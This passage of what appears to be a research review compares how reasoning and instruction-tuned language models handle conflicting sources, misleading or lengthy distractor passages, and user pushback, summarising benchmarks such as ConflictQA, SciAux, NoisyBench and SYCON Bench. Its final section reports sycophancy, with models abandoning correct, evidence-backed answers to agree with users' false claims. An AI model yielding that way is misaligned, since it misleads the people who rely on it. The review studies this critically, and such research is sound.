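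Zhao and colleagues suggest that false text hurts the thinking mode more because reasoning models "likely" rely more on text. They did not test this conjecture, for example by changing the length of the passages while keeping the facts the same. The two-source results give it some support. Without thinking, DeepSeek-V3.2 kept 51% of its conflict-free score when the triples were false and 70% when the text was false. With thinking, it kept 67% and 48%, so it seems to rely more on the text when thinking. Hedging also explains part of this, because the thinking mode's 12.6-point deficit with false text shrinks to 4.7 points when measured by F1.

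The same calculation makes the results look worse across the whole benchmark. By exact match, the 12 models score between 30% and 45% for judgement on single-source questions. The reasoning models fall in the upper part of that range, with o3-mini at 45.3%, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking at 40.7% and DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking at 36.7%. GPT-5.1, a general model, scores 42.0%.

Models sometimes fail even without a conflict, so it is fair to compare each model's score with what it would get by picking a source at random and then answering as accurately as it does on the conflict-free questions. For o3-mini, that baseline is 43.5%. No model beat its own baseline by more than 5 points, and several fell below it. Every model also had a lower F1 than it would have had by correctly listing both answers every time. GPT-4o came closest, with an average of 62.4%.

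Poor judgement here is partly a result of the design, which leaves a model little besides its own memory to break the tie.

### When detail passes for reliability

Zhao and colleagues also ran the benchmark with a prompt to reason step by step. When the triples were false, this prompt raised exact match for 11 of the 12 models and slightly lowered it for o3-mini. When the text was false, weaker models such as Qwen3-8B and Open-Mistral-7B made more mistakes with the prompt, while GPT-5.1 and the reasoning models still improved.

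Reasoning, then, mainly made the weaker models rely more on the text and less on the triples. GPT-5.1 improved in both mirrored conditions, as expected if reasoning improves judgement. The prompt made less difference to the reasoning models, perhaps because they already reason without it.

When the text was false, the models often justified choosing it by citing its detailed context. GPT-4o did this in the case where it had first listed both cities and then, reasoning step by step, kept only the wrong one. The question was where the person who said "The sky is no longer the limit" had died. One passage attributed the quotation to Richard Nixon. Another, a 213-word passage about Los Angeles, falsely included his death there in the city's history. The correct answer, New York City, was in a single triple.

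The Los Angeles passage was about the city as a whole, so its length was no reason to believe its claim about Nixon. In ConflictQA, both true and false passages are longer than triples, so length doesn't indicate which source is correct.

Models also rely more on structured data when it is more detailed. In *Format as a Prior*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave ten models pairs of conflicting claims presented as prose, tables, knowledge-graph triples or infoboxes, the fact boxes on Wikipedia pages. They left out any claim that a model could produce from memory in 16 attempts. When both sources had the same format, the models favoured the one with more entries, for example 12 triples over 4. The models also chose triples over prose more often as the number of triples grew. Damaging a structured source's brackets and separators made the models rely on it less, even though its facts were unchanged.

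When Liu and colleagues held the number of facts equal, models preferred prose, and only 34% of the answers that sided with one source followed the triples. In ConflictQA, all 12 models favored the triples on single-source questions. One possible reason for the difference is that a true passage in ConflictQA is a general encyclopedia summary in which the answer may be a minor detail, while the triples state it outright. Liu and colleagues instead used passages written to support a particular claim. A model's preference for text or triples therefore seems to depend on how plainly each source presents the answer, as well as on its format.

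The models were also less likely to mention both claims when the formats were mixed (3% to 24% of responses) than when both sources were prose. Liu and colleagues then adjusted three models so that each source received equal attention, meaning equal weight in the calculations that produce the next word. The models mentioned both claims more often, but their preferences hardly changed when they chose one side, which suggests that mentioning both sources and choosing well between them are separate problems.

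*Trust, but Don't Verify* similarly finds that a source's presentation matters. With thinking on, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus were slightly more swayed by sources with plausible-sounding methods, and Qwen3 32B was less swayed by sources that gave almost no supporting detail.

### A two-stage remedy

Zhao and colleagues propose a prompting method called XoT, short for explanation-based thinking, to stop models from settling on a favourite source too early. In the first stage, the model lists every answer the evidence could support and writes a short explanation for each, without judging which is right. The explanations are supposed to leave out where the evidence came from. In the second, the model compares the explanations and picks an answer.

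The researchers tested XoT on six models and emphasised its gains with false triples, where Qwen3-8B's F1 on single-source questions more than doubled, from 21.9% to 46.1%. But in the mirrored condition, with false text, its exact match fell from 52.4% to 21.6%. Averaging the two conditions shows what XoT changed:

| Single-source questions, exact match | Judgement: direct prompt / XoT | Preference for triples: direct prompt / XoT |
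|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30.0% / 17.5% | 44.8 / 8.2 points |
| Open-Mistral-7B | 30.3% / 13.9% | 33.6 / 9.1 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40.1% / 40.1% | 7.4 / 0.6 points |
| GPT-4o | 39.6% / 42.5% | 13.9 / −1.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking on | 36.7% / 36.5% | 6.9 / 0.0 points |
| o3-mini | 45.3% / 39.3% | 14.5 / −1.0 points |

XoT nearly eliminated the preference for triples in the four stronger models, but only GPT-4o's judgement improved. The two small models did far worse, apparently because they listed every candidate in the first stage and then failed to narrow the list. With false text, Qwen3-8B's F1 under XoT was 55.4%, more than 30 points above its exact match.

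XoT worked better on two-source questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking each gained about 5 points in judgement, because they improved when the triples were false and didn't get worse when the text was false. o3-mini's average barely changed, and the small models still got worse.

In the Nixon example, XoT led GPT-4o to the right answer, New York City. However, in the first-stage explanations, GPT-4o described one candidate as coming from a "structured triple" and the other from "unstructured text", despite being instructed to leave the sources out. It could therefore still have favoured one format in the second stage, so the example does not show that it weighed the two claims on their merits.

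### Repetition and order

Search results often contain several versions of the same claim, and copies should count for less than independent sources. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) tested whether models give copies less weight. The test used GroupQA, a dataset of 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, with an average of nine web documents per question.

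The test started with a model's own answer to a question and then added up to ten documents that opposed it. In one version the documents were all different, and in the other they were paraphrases of a single document.

| Model | Changed its answer: different documents | Changed its answer: paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% |
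| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

All four models changed their answers more often when they saw paraphrases than when they saw different documents. For Llama, different documents changed more answers when there were only one or two of them, and paraphrases changed more as the number grew. The rate for DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small reasoning-tuned model, was 8.9 points higher with paraphrases. The difference for the other three models ranged from 6.4 to 11.9 points, but none of them is a matched comparison for DeepSeek-R1-8B.

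Repetition mattered less when the model had already been given one document on each side. All the models then changed their answers less often, and a new document influenced Llama more than another paraphrase did. Some smaller models still gave more weight to the paraphrases in some cases. When asked, the models detected the disagreement about 90% of the time.

Naphade also found that step-by-step reasoning changed the models' probability of answering "yes" by less than half a percentage point on average, and concluded that the reasoning mostly justified an answer the models had already chosen. But Naphade's prompt had the models give an initial answer before reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about models that reason before they answer.

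The order of the documents had a smaller effect. Llama was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the document supporting it came first. In ConflictQA, Zhao and colleagues swapped the order of text and triples on single-source questions, which changed exact match by an average of about 5 points for the general models and 2 points for the reasoning models. When the text was false, the swap changed DeepSeek-V3.2's exact match by 7.6 points with thinking off and 4.5 with it on. Thinking made the model more consistent across orders but not clearly better at choosing a source.

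Repetition can outweigh a source's apparent authority. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 instruction-tuned models conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations. Both claims appeared in the same table format, so neither had an advantage in style. The models generally trusted government sources most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts.

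When the researchers showed a social media account's table twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's. The second copy came from the same account, so it added no evidence. But when two different accounts supported the claim and the table appeared only once, the models still favoured the government's. The models responded more to repeated text than to the number of sources.

The models in this experiment chose between answers without reasoning first, so the results cannot show whether reasoning would help them spot a duplicate. Telling them to assess each source's credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Schuster and colleagues had more success when they trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to give the same answer whether or not a table was repeated, and also used a prompt about credibility. In conflicts between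 a government source and an unattributed one, the effect of repetition fell by 79%, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source.

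## When the supplied passages are misleading or irrelevant

In ConflictQA, one of the supplied sources always supported the right answer, but search results sometimes contain only wrong or irrelevant passages. The model then has to rely on what it learned in training and decide how much of the text to ignore.

### Science questions with false background

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking in a Crowd*, tested this with SciAux, a set of 6,828 multiple-choice questions from school lessons on subjects such as biology, physics and figurative language. For each question, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote six background snippets, averaging about 35 tokens. Two were helpful, two were on the same topic but irrelevant, and two were misleading, meaning they contradicted the lesson. The snippets came before the question and its options in the prompt.

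One question asked which figure of speech appears in the remark that nobody goes to a certain restaurant anymore because it's too crowded. The options were paradox (the correct answer) and apostrophe (addressing someone absent). The first misleading snippet wrongly defined a paradox as an exaggeration. The second described apostrophe as only a punctuation mark, which made the wrong option look worse and so was unlikely to mislead. The results therefore average over strongly and weakly misleading snippets.

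The researchers ran Qwen3-8B and Tencent's Hunyuan-7B with thinking on and off, so each comparison uses a single set of weights. However, *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that turning thinking off does not always prevent visible reasoning.

| Snippets in the prompt | Qwen: thinking off / on | Hunyuan: thinking off / on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.35% / 96.22% | 70.09% / 83.06% |
| One helpful | 90.28% / 97.06% | 81.62% / 89.29% |
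| Two irrelevant | 86.17% / 94.86% | 72.99% / 82.47% |
| One misleading | 76.20% / 79.87% | 69.70% / 71.15% |
| Two misleading | 74.87% / 77.03% | 63.59% / 62.48% |
| One misleading, one irrelevant | 78.94% / 84.31% | 69.93% / 72.22% |
| One misleading, one helpful | 85.76% / 93.01% | 74.40% / 83.26% |

The researchers concluded that thinking amplifies the damage from misleading information, and the drops in accuracy support this. Two misleading snippets lowered Qwen's accuracy by 19.2 points with thinking and 11.5 without, and Hunyuan's by 20.6 and 6.5. But Qwen was still more accurate with thinking in all 13 combinations of snippets tested, including the one with no snippets, and Hunyuan was in 12. Hunyuan did better without thinking only when given two misleading snippets, and that difference, about 76 of 6,828 questions, could be chance.

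Misleading snippets removed most of the benefit of thinking but did not clearly make thinking worse than answering directly. Qwen's advantage from thinking fell from 9.9 points with no snippets to 2.2 points with two misleading ones.

Thinking helped much more when the prompt also contained evidence against the falsehood. With one misleading and one helpful snippet, thinking raised Qwen's score by 7.3 points and Hunyuan's by 8.9. When an irrelevant snippet replaced the helpful one, those gains fell to 5.4 and 2.3 points, respectively. Thinking did not consistently help in ConflictQA. The difference may be that the models tested on SciAux already knew most of the science and could use it to judge which snippet was right.

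### Three measures of the damage

Absolute accuracy and the drop from a clean baseline can rank two modes in opposite orders, as they do for Qwen. A third measure looks at individual questions:

share overturned = (right before, wrong after) / (right before)

SciAux's published totals give only a minimum for the share of initially correct answers that the snippets turned wrong. That minimum is the drop in accuracy divided by the baseline accuracy. The true share is higher if the snippets also turned some wrong answers into right ones.

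| Effect of two misleading snippets | Qwen: off / on | Hunyuan: off / on |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.9% / 77.0% | 63.6% / 62.5% |
| Drop from baseline | 11.5 / 19.2 points | 6.5 / 20.6 points |
| Minimum share of right answers overturned | 13% / 20% | 9% / 25% |

Someone choosing a mode for a product should look at accuracy, because it measures how often users will get right answers. The drop in accuracy also depends on the baseline. If the snippets were equally persuasive in both modes and spoiled 20% of right answers in each, Qwen would lose 19.2 points with thinking and 17.3 without. It actually lost only 11.5 points without thinking, so the higher baseline with thinking explains only part of the gap.

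The rest may come from the 10.9% of questions that Qwen, without any snippets, answered correctly only when it was thinking. These questions are probably harder, so a false snippet could easily disrupt the reasoning. If most of the losses were on these questions, thinking merely stopped helping, but if they were on questions that Qwen could answer without thinking, thinking did harm. The study compares the two modes question by question only for prompts without snippets, so it doesn't show which happened.

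The same limit applies to its analysis of why thinking fails. The researchers sorted the faulty traces into types such as over-analysis and the misuse of a correct rule, but the traces came from questions without snippets, so they don't show that the models were building a case for a false premise. Response lengths do show that misleading snippets affected the reasoning, because thinking responses were longest with misleading snippets and shortest with helpful ones.

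### Right answers that thinking overturns

*Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares results on individual questions across the two modes. The experiment used TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and supplied no documents, so it tests memory rather than the use of evidence. It still shows how much the choice of denominator matters.

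| Qwen3 size | Right without thinking | Thinking made a wrong answer right (share of all questions) | Thinking made a right answer wrong (share of all questions) | Thinking made a right answer wrong (share of previously right answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 24.7% | 12.32% | 5.38% | 21.8% |
| 4B | 39.8% | 12.15% | 5.83% | 14.7% |
| 8B | 52.2% | 11.74% | 7.50% | 14.4% |
| 14B | 59.1% | 10.45% | 6.75% | 11.4% |
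| 32B | 61.2% | 10.22% | 6.27% | 10.2% |

The smallest model had the fewest overturned answers as a share of all questions, but the most as a share of the answers it had originally got right, because it had so few right answers to begin with. The paper's text describes the 8B model's 7.50% as a share of originally correct answers, but by the table's definition it is a share of all questions.

Thinking corrected more answers than it spoiled at every model size, raising overall accuracy by 4 to 7 points. Some of the overturned answers may have changed by chance, since a model that samples its words at random can give different answers in two runs of the same mode. The reasoning traces for the overturned answers often contained signs of doubt, such as "Hmm, not sure".

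To reduce these losses, the researchers modified the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used for R1, which compares each response with the others in its group. If every response in the group comes from thinking mode, the comparison can't show whether a direct answer would have been better. Their method, MARGO, therefore includes direct answers in the same group. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, and the model is right half the time with thinking but always right without it. In a group of only thinking responses, the mean is 0, so a wrong response falls 1 below it. In a group split evenly between the two modes, the mean is 0.5, so a wrong thinking response falls 1.5 below it and training discourages it more strongly. MARGO made Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B more accurate on factual questions without making them worse at mathematics.

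Results vary widely between model families. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compared factual recall with and without thinking in 30 pairs of models or modes. Thinking improved accuracy in 18 pairs, and its effect ranged from a loss of 11.0 points to a gain of 17.3, with an average gain of 2.3. Most of the losses came from models declining to answer more often rather than answering incorrectly.

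### Stated facts and their consequences

Even when the supplied information is true, thinking may help a model use it in one way and hurt its use in another. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated environments where a program records the exact state. In the main environment, a small grid of rooms and objects, some questions were about facts the model could read directly from its observations, and others were about consequences, such as which tiles would still be passable after a flood spread.

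| Error rate in the grid | Claude Sonnet 4.6: thinking off / on | Claude Opus 4.6: thinking off / on |
|---|---|---|
| Stated facts | 2.8% / 1.1% | 3.7% / 1.7% |
| Consequences | 19.7% / 24.0% | 20.1% / 25.2% |

The researchers suggest, but did not test, that predicting consequences is open-ended and that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to invent plausible steps. The models may instead have trusted text too much, because some of the harder levels contained notice boards that contradicted what the model could observe. Models in general gave written notices too much weight. Even an accurate notice raised Opus 4.6's error rate on one level from 28.4% to 42.0%.

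The increase in errors about consequences did not appear in the benchmark's other two environments. In chess, thinking slightly reduced these errors for both Claude models. On questions about computer terminal logs, Sonnet's overall accuracy rose from 79.2% without thinking to 86.2% at the highest thinking setting, and it improved on every kind of question.

The chess experiment also included misleading text. The models saw a diagram of the board, and one version of the prompt added a standard one-line description of the position with two pieces swapped. The table shows the share of wrong answers on about 350 questions.

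| Model | Thinking off: no line / false line | Thinking on: no line / false line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.7% / 39.7% | 19.8% / 26.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% / 33.0% | 24.7% / 25.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.3% / 48.9% | 0.3% / 4.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.9% / 54.3% | 22.4% / 22.1% |

This repeats the SciAux pattern in newer and stronger models. The false line hurt more, or helped less, with thinking on than with it off, but every model made far fewer errors with thinking on. Without thinking, GPT-5.4-mini did better with the false line, perhaps because the line placed all but two of the pieces correctly.

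It is less certain how much better the models do with thinking on. By default, they had about 16,000 tokens for thinking but only 256 for an answer, so a model with thinking off had little room to reason. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons between thinking and standard models overstate the difference in ability. But a larger token budget can't explain why thinking made the Claude models worse at predicting consequences in the grid.

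### Long distractors

The snippets in SciAux were two or three sentences long, but real prompts can contain thousands of words of irrelevant material. For *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) built NoisyBench from 11 existing datasets covering document questions, reasoning, alignment and tool use. They gave seven reasoning models 2,766 questions, each in a clean version and in three versions with different distractors: random documents, a random chat history, or a "hard negative", which is on a similar topic to the question but does not help to answer it. The distractors averaged more than 12,000 tokens on most of the datasets.

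| Average score | Clean | Random documents | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

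The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, comes from the last row and depends heavily on the researchers' use of a harmonic mean, which gives the most weight to the lowest scores. Much of the drop comes from one customer-service test, where the small DeepSeek model's score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary mean, the model's overall score would have fallen by about 45%. The 80% is also a relative drop. In points, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more than the small model (29.8 against 26.1).

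The damage also varied by task. Hard negatives cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 87.3 to 37.4 on MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics. On a test of social bias, Gemini's score fell from 94.0 to 60.5 and R1's from 93.0 to 33.7. The paper's discussion attributes these two drops to random documents, but its results table lists them under hard negatives. With random documents, the two models still scored 90.0 and 87.0.

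NoisyBench shows that long distractors can badly mislead reasoning models. Its main results include no instruction-tuned models, which Lee and colleagues list as a limitation, so it doesn't show that distractors mislead reasoning models more than instruction-tuned ones.

### The same weights among many documents

*Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (Zhang, Meng and Collier, 2026) compared thinking on and off in only one model, Qwen3-8B. Each question needed facts from two documents, which the researchers hid among 16 distractors. In one version of the prompt, they also told the model that the answer was in two documents that did not contain it.

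When the prompt pointed to the wrong documents, models without thinking tended to follow it, which lowered their accuracy on MuSiQue. Qwen3-8B in thinking mode stayed accurate and varied little, but it used about six times as many output tokens on the second dataset, NeoQA, which uses invented news stories. When the right documents were in the middle or at the end of the collection, pointing to them raised accuracy on MuSiQue by more than 8 points without thinking but by only about 5 with it, apparently because the model was already finding more of them when it used thinking.

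Zhang and colleagues also report that the thinking mode did at least as well with the 16 distractors as without them, although their appendix shows that the distractors lowered its accuracy on MuSiQue. The experiment is still evidence against the idea that thinking generally makes a model easier to distract. The extra documents were mostly irrelevant rather than false, and irrelevant snippets did little harm in SciAux either.

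In *Learning to Program Retrievals* (2026), thinking also helped on average when models worked with real search results, often most on questions that needed several facts. The exception was Search-R1, a system trained to search through reinforcement learning, which scored slightly lower on average with thinking. Training in thinking mode had made it reason more and search less, so it gathered less evidence.

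### Does longer reasoning cause the errors?

In NoisyBench, models reasoned longer and were less accurate when a distractor more closely resembled the question. A hard question can cause both long reasoning and errors, so this pattern doesn't show that long reasoning causes the errors. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that a reasoning model was less accurate on the mathematics problems where it wrote the most, and 78% of those problems were in the two hardest of five difficulty levels.

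Comparing several answers to the same question holds the question's difficulty constant. Lee and colleagues had models answer each question five times and ranked the answers by length. With hard negatives in the prompt, longer answers were less accurate for every model and dataset in this analysis. On clean prompts the result depended on the dataset, and on MuSiQue longer answers were more accurate. Length could still be a symptom of error rather than its cause, since a model whose reasoning has already gone wrong may keep writing as a result.

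A stricter test is to control how much the model reasons. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) did this with a trivial task. Each prompt mentioned two things, such as an apple and an orange, added irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and then asked how many fruits there were. The answer was always two. The researchers either asked for a set amount of reasoning or let the model decide how much to reason and ranked five answers per question by reasoning length.

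With irrelevant probabilities in the prompt, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it did little or no reasoning. Its accuracy fell to about 85–90% as its reasoning grew, whether the researchers or the model set the length. With irrelevant code, it fell to about 80% when the researchers set the length. The question needed no reasoning, and thinking made the same model less accurate than answering directly.

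When DeepSeek R1 was given five irrelevant probabilities in the prompt and chose its own answer length, its accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. The researchers saw no such drop when they set the length, so longer answers seem mostly to have accompanied R1's errors rather than caused them. OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable with the irrelevant probabilities, and it became more accurate with irrelevant code when asked to reason more. Extended reasoning did not reduce the models' accuracy on standard arithmetic problems, including a set with irrelevant details.

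More reasoning also has not reliably improved performance when the evidence is noisy or missing. *SealQA* (2025) tested models on questions written to bring up conflicting or unhelpful search results, and performance often levelled off or declined early as models reasoned more. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models answering from memory and found that more reasoning brought no consistent improvement for most of them.

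One possible reason is that models become worse at reading the prompt once they start reasoning. *RecaLLM* (2026) tested models by having them solve a mathematics problem and then use the result to look up an entry in a list. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct found the right entry 80.6% of the time when asked for it directly, but completed it correctly only 40.7% of the time after solving the problem correctly, even when the result was restated and the beginning of the entry was supplied. Llama is an instruction-tuned model, so this weakness is not specific to reasoning training, though a model that writes long reasoning traces would have more opportunities to show it.

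### Rewarding a model for finding the useful part

Lee and colleagues also tried to make three reasoning models more resistant to distractors. They built a training set whose prompts could include a distractor, a useful hint, both or neither. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded the model only for a correct final answer. A second version added a rationale-aware reward, or RARE. To earn it, the model had to copy or paraphrase the useful information between special tags, and another model had to judge that the tagged text matched the reference.

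| Average score with hard negatives | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Special prompt only | 25.0 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| Imitating example responses | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, answer reward | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, answer reward and RARE | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

The combined reward gave the best average for all three models, and the share of traces in which the model got distracted fell during training. However, RARE itself added only about 2 points. For the two smaller models, most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning on prompts with distractors.

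This suggests that reinforcement learning does not in itself make a model easy to distract, and that the training prompts matter a great deal. Xu and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model on pairs of documents that supported different answers. However, RARE needs a reference for each training question that marks which information is useful, and real search results don't include one. Lee and colleagues had a language model write many of the hints, then filtered out any that gave away the answer.

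## When the user hints at a wrong answer or disputes the evidence

In everyday use, wrong suggestions often come from the user rather than from a document. The user may propose an answer, cite an expert or simply object. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy.

Experimenters can measure how often a hint changes a model's answer and how often the model's reasoning mentions the hint's influence. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

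### Climate claims under pressure

In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) took 770 claims from two US National Climate Assessments, reports in which experts attach a confidence level to each finding. They asked models which level the experts had given each claim: very high, high, medium or low.

The model was tested with four levels of evidence. At the first, it saw only the claim. The second added a summary of the supporting research, the third added a description of research gaps, and the fourth added the experts' explanation of their rating.

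At each level, the researchers used a neutral prompt and three kinds of user pressure. The user either said they believed the evidence was weak, challenged the rating as too high, or cited other researchers who doubted the evidence. The user always pushed for a rating at the far end of the scale, such as "low" for a claim that the experts had rated "high".

The 19 models had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. More evidence generally made them more accurate under neutral prompts but did not reliably protect them from pressure from the user. The table shows the accuracy of four instruction-tuned models when the user cited other researchers.

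| Model | Claim only | Supporting research added | Research gaps added | Experts' explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |

Evidence helped Mistral and Qwen, but Gemma and Llama became less accurate with the supporting research and even less accurate with the research gaps. Koneru and colleagues suggest that uncertainties given on their own leave models more room to reinterpret the evidence in the user's favour. All four models did best with the experts' explanation, which describes the experts' confidence in standard terms and so nearly states the answer. Even then, they got 41% to 53% of the claims wrong.

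The most damaging kind of pressure also varied by model. When the models saw only the claim, pressure that cited other researchers cut Mistral-7B's accuracy from 52.9% to 4.3%, but Llama-3.1-8B's only from 31.8% to 28.3%. Challenging the rating cut Llama's accuracy to 14.7%.

Larger models were not always more robust. When models were given only the claim and the user cited other researchers, Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-3-4B got every answer wrong, while the smaller Gemma-3-270M scored 54.2%, the same as under the neutral prompt. But the experts had rated 53.9% of the claims "high", so a model that always answered "high" would have scored about the same, and Gemma-3-270M may have been ignoring both the user and the claim.

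The wording of the prompts makes it hard to tell how much of this is sycophancy. Each sample pressure prompt ends by asking the model to "rate it accordingly", so a model that changed its rating may have been following an instruction rather than accepting the user's view of the evidence.

### A wider spread is not more yielding

The study also compared reasoning-distilled models with instruction-tuned ones of the same size in the Qwen family. This comparison used ordinal variance, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the four ratings. If the ratings are numbered from 0 to 3 and *p* is the probability of each:

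ordinal variance = sum of *p* × (rating − mean rating)²

A model that assigns 90% probability to "high" and 10% to "medium" has a variance of 0.09. With a 70/30 split, the variance is 0.21.

| Size | Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 14B | 0.063–0.111 | 0.196–0.284 |
| 32B | 0.067–0.093 | 0.205–0.285 |

The distilled models spread their probability more widely at both sizes. But a model with a narrow spread can still favour the wrong answer. Gemma-3-4B's variance never exceeded 0.092, yet its accuracy was 0% in the condition described above. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, had a variance of at least 0.574 and scored 44.3% in that condition. Variance also doesn't measure yielding, which is a shift towards the user's answer when the pressure is added, because it describes a single set of probabilities and not which way they moved.

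The scoring method also put the distilled models at a disadvantage. Koneru and colleagues calculated the probability of each answer letter immediately after the prompt, so models trained to reason before answering had no chance to do so. The wider spread may reflect only these models' probabilities before reasoning.

### How room to reply changes the result

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, shows that this kind of scoring can mislead. Four small models answered multiple-choice questions, and the user then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" OLMo-2 7B never changed its answer when it had to respond immediately, but it abandoned 19.7% of its right answers when it could write a full reply first.

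A full reply also let the models correct their mistakes. The table shows results on a standard set of exam questions, with the Qwen models' thinking mode off.

| Model | Maximum reply | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
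| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |

Whether an objection helps overall depends on these two rates and on how often the model was right to begin with:

change in accuracy = (share wrong × correction rate) − (share right × rate of giving up)

Qwen3-4B initially answered 66% of questions correctly. After the objection, with long replies, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers (a gain of 0.34 × 43.2% = 14.7 points) and abandoned 13.6% of its correct ones (a loss of 0.66 × 13.6% = 9.0 points), so its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. At the same two rates, the objection would lower accuracy if the model started above 76%.

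A test that limits replies to a few words hides most self-correction, which matters when comparing reasoning-tuned and instruction-tuned models. Tests that report only how often answers change also obscure it. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which tested eleven frontier models, notes that when a question has a true answer, a single flip rate combines corrections with cases where the model gives in to the user. The models' rankings when the user stated an opposing opinion were also almost unrelated to their rankings when the user merely challenged the answer, so a model's resistance to one kind of pressure is a poor predictor of its resistance to the other.

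### Holding out over several turns

The most direct evidence that reasoning-tuned models resist users better comes from longer conversations. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON Bench, a set of 500 five-turn conversations. In debates, the researchers assigned the model a position and had the user repeat the same disagreement without giving reasons. In the other conversations, the user asked a question containing a stereotype or false assumption, then defended that belief with personal experience, claims that others agreed, and similar arguments.

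GPT-4o judged each reply. The main score is the average turn at which the model first departed from the expected position, so a higher score means the model kept to that position longer.

| Type of conversation | DeepSeek V3 / R1 | GPT-4o / o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 4.16 / 4.85 | 4.67 / 4.97 |
| Stereotypes | 1.99 / 2.72 | 1.23 / 2.31 |
| False assumptions | 2.88 / 3.21 | 2.92 / 2.98 |

The reasoning model held out longer in every comparison. R1 and V3 share a base model, so they are the better-matched pair. R1 also led V3 on false assumptions under all four alternative system prompts. But GPT-4o led o3-mini by 0.07 to 0.24 turns under those prompts, so o3-mini's small advantage on factual errors depended on the prompt.

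When they failed, the instruction-tuned models V3 and GPT-4o tended to accept the user's assumption at once, while the reasoning-tuned models R1 and o3-mini typically offered arguments and context before giving in. Some of the reasoning-tuned models' advantage may therefore come from giving in more gradually.

A model is also sometimes right to change its position. *FIGS* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark, points out that SYCON Bench never gives the model a valid reason to do so. A model that ignored everything the user said after the first turn would score very well on it.

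In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked models factual questions with one right answer. Whenever a model answered correctly, the user raised eight objections in random order, including simple doubt, rudeness, claims of expertise, and suggestions of a particular wrong answer.

Eight of nine reasoning models were more consistent than GPT-4o, with Claude 4.5 the exception. The consistency measure gave each round less than half the weight of the one before, so a model's score depended mainly on whether it held out in the early rounds. Unweighted average accuracy across the rounds was 91.3% for GPT-4o, 89.9% for R1 and 86.3% for Claude 4.5.

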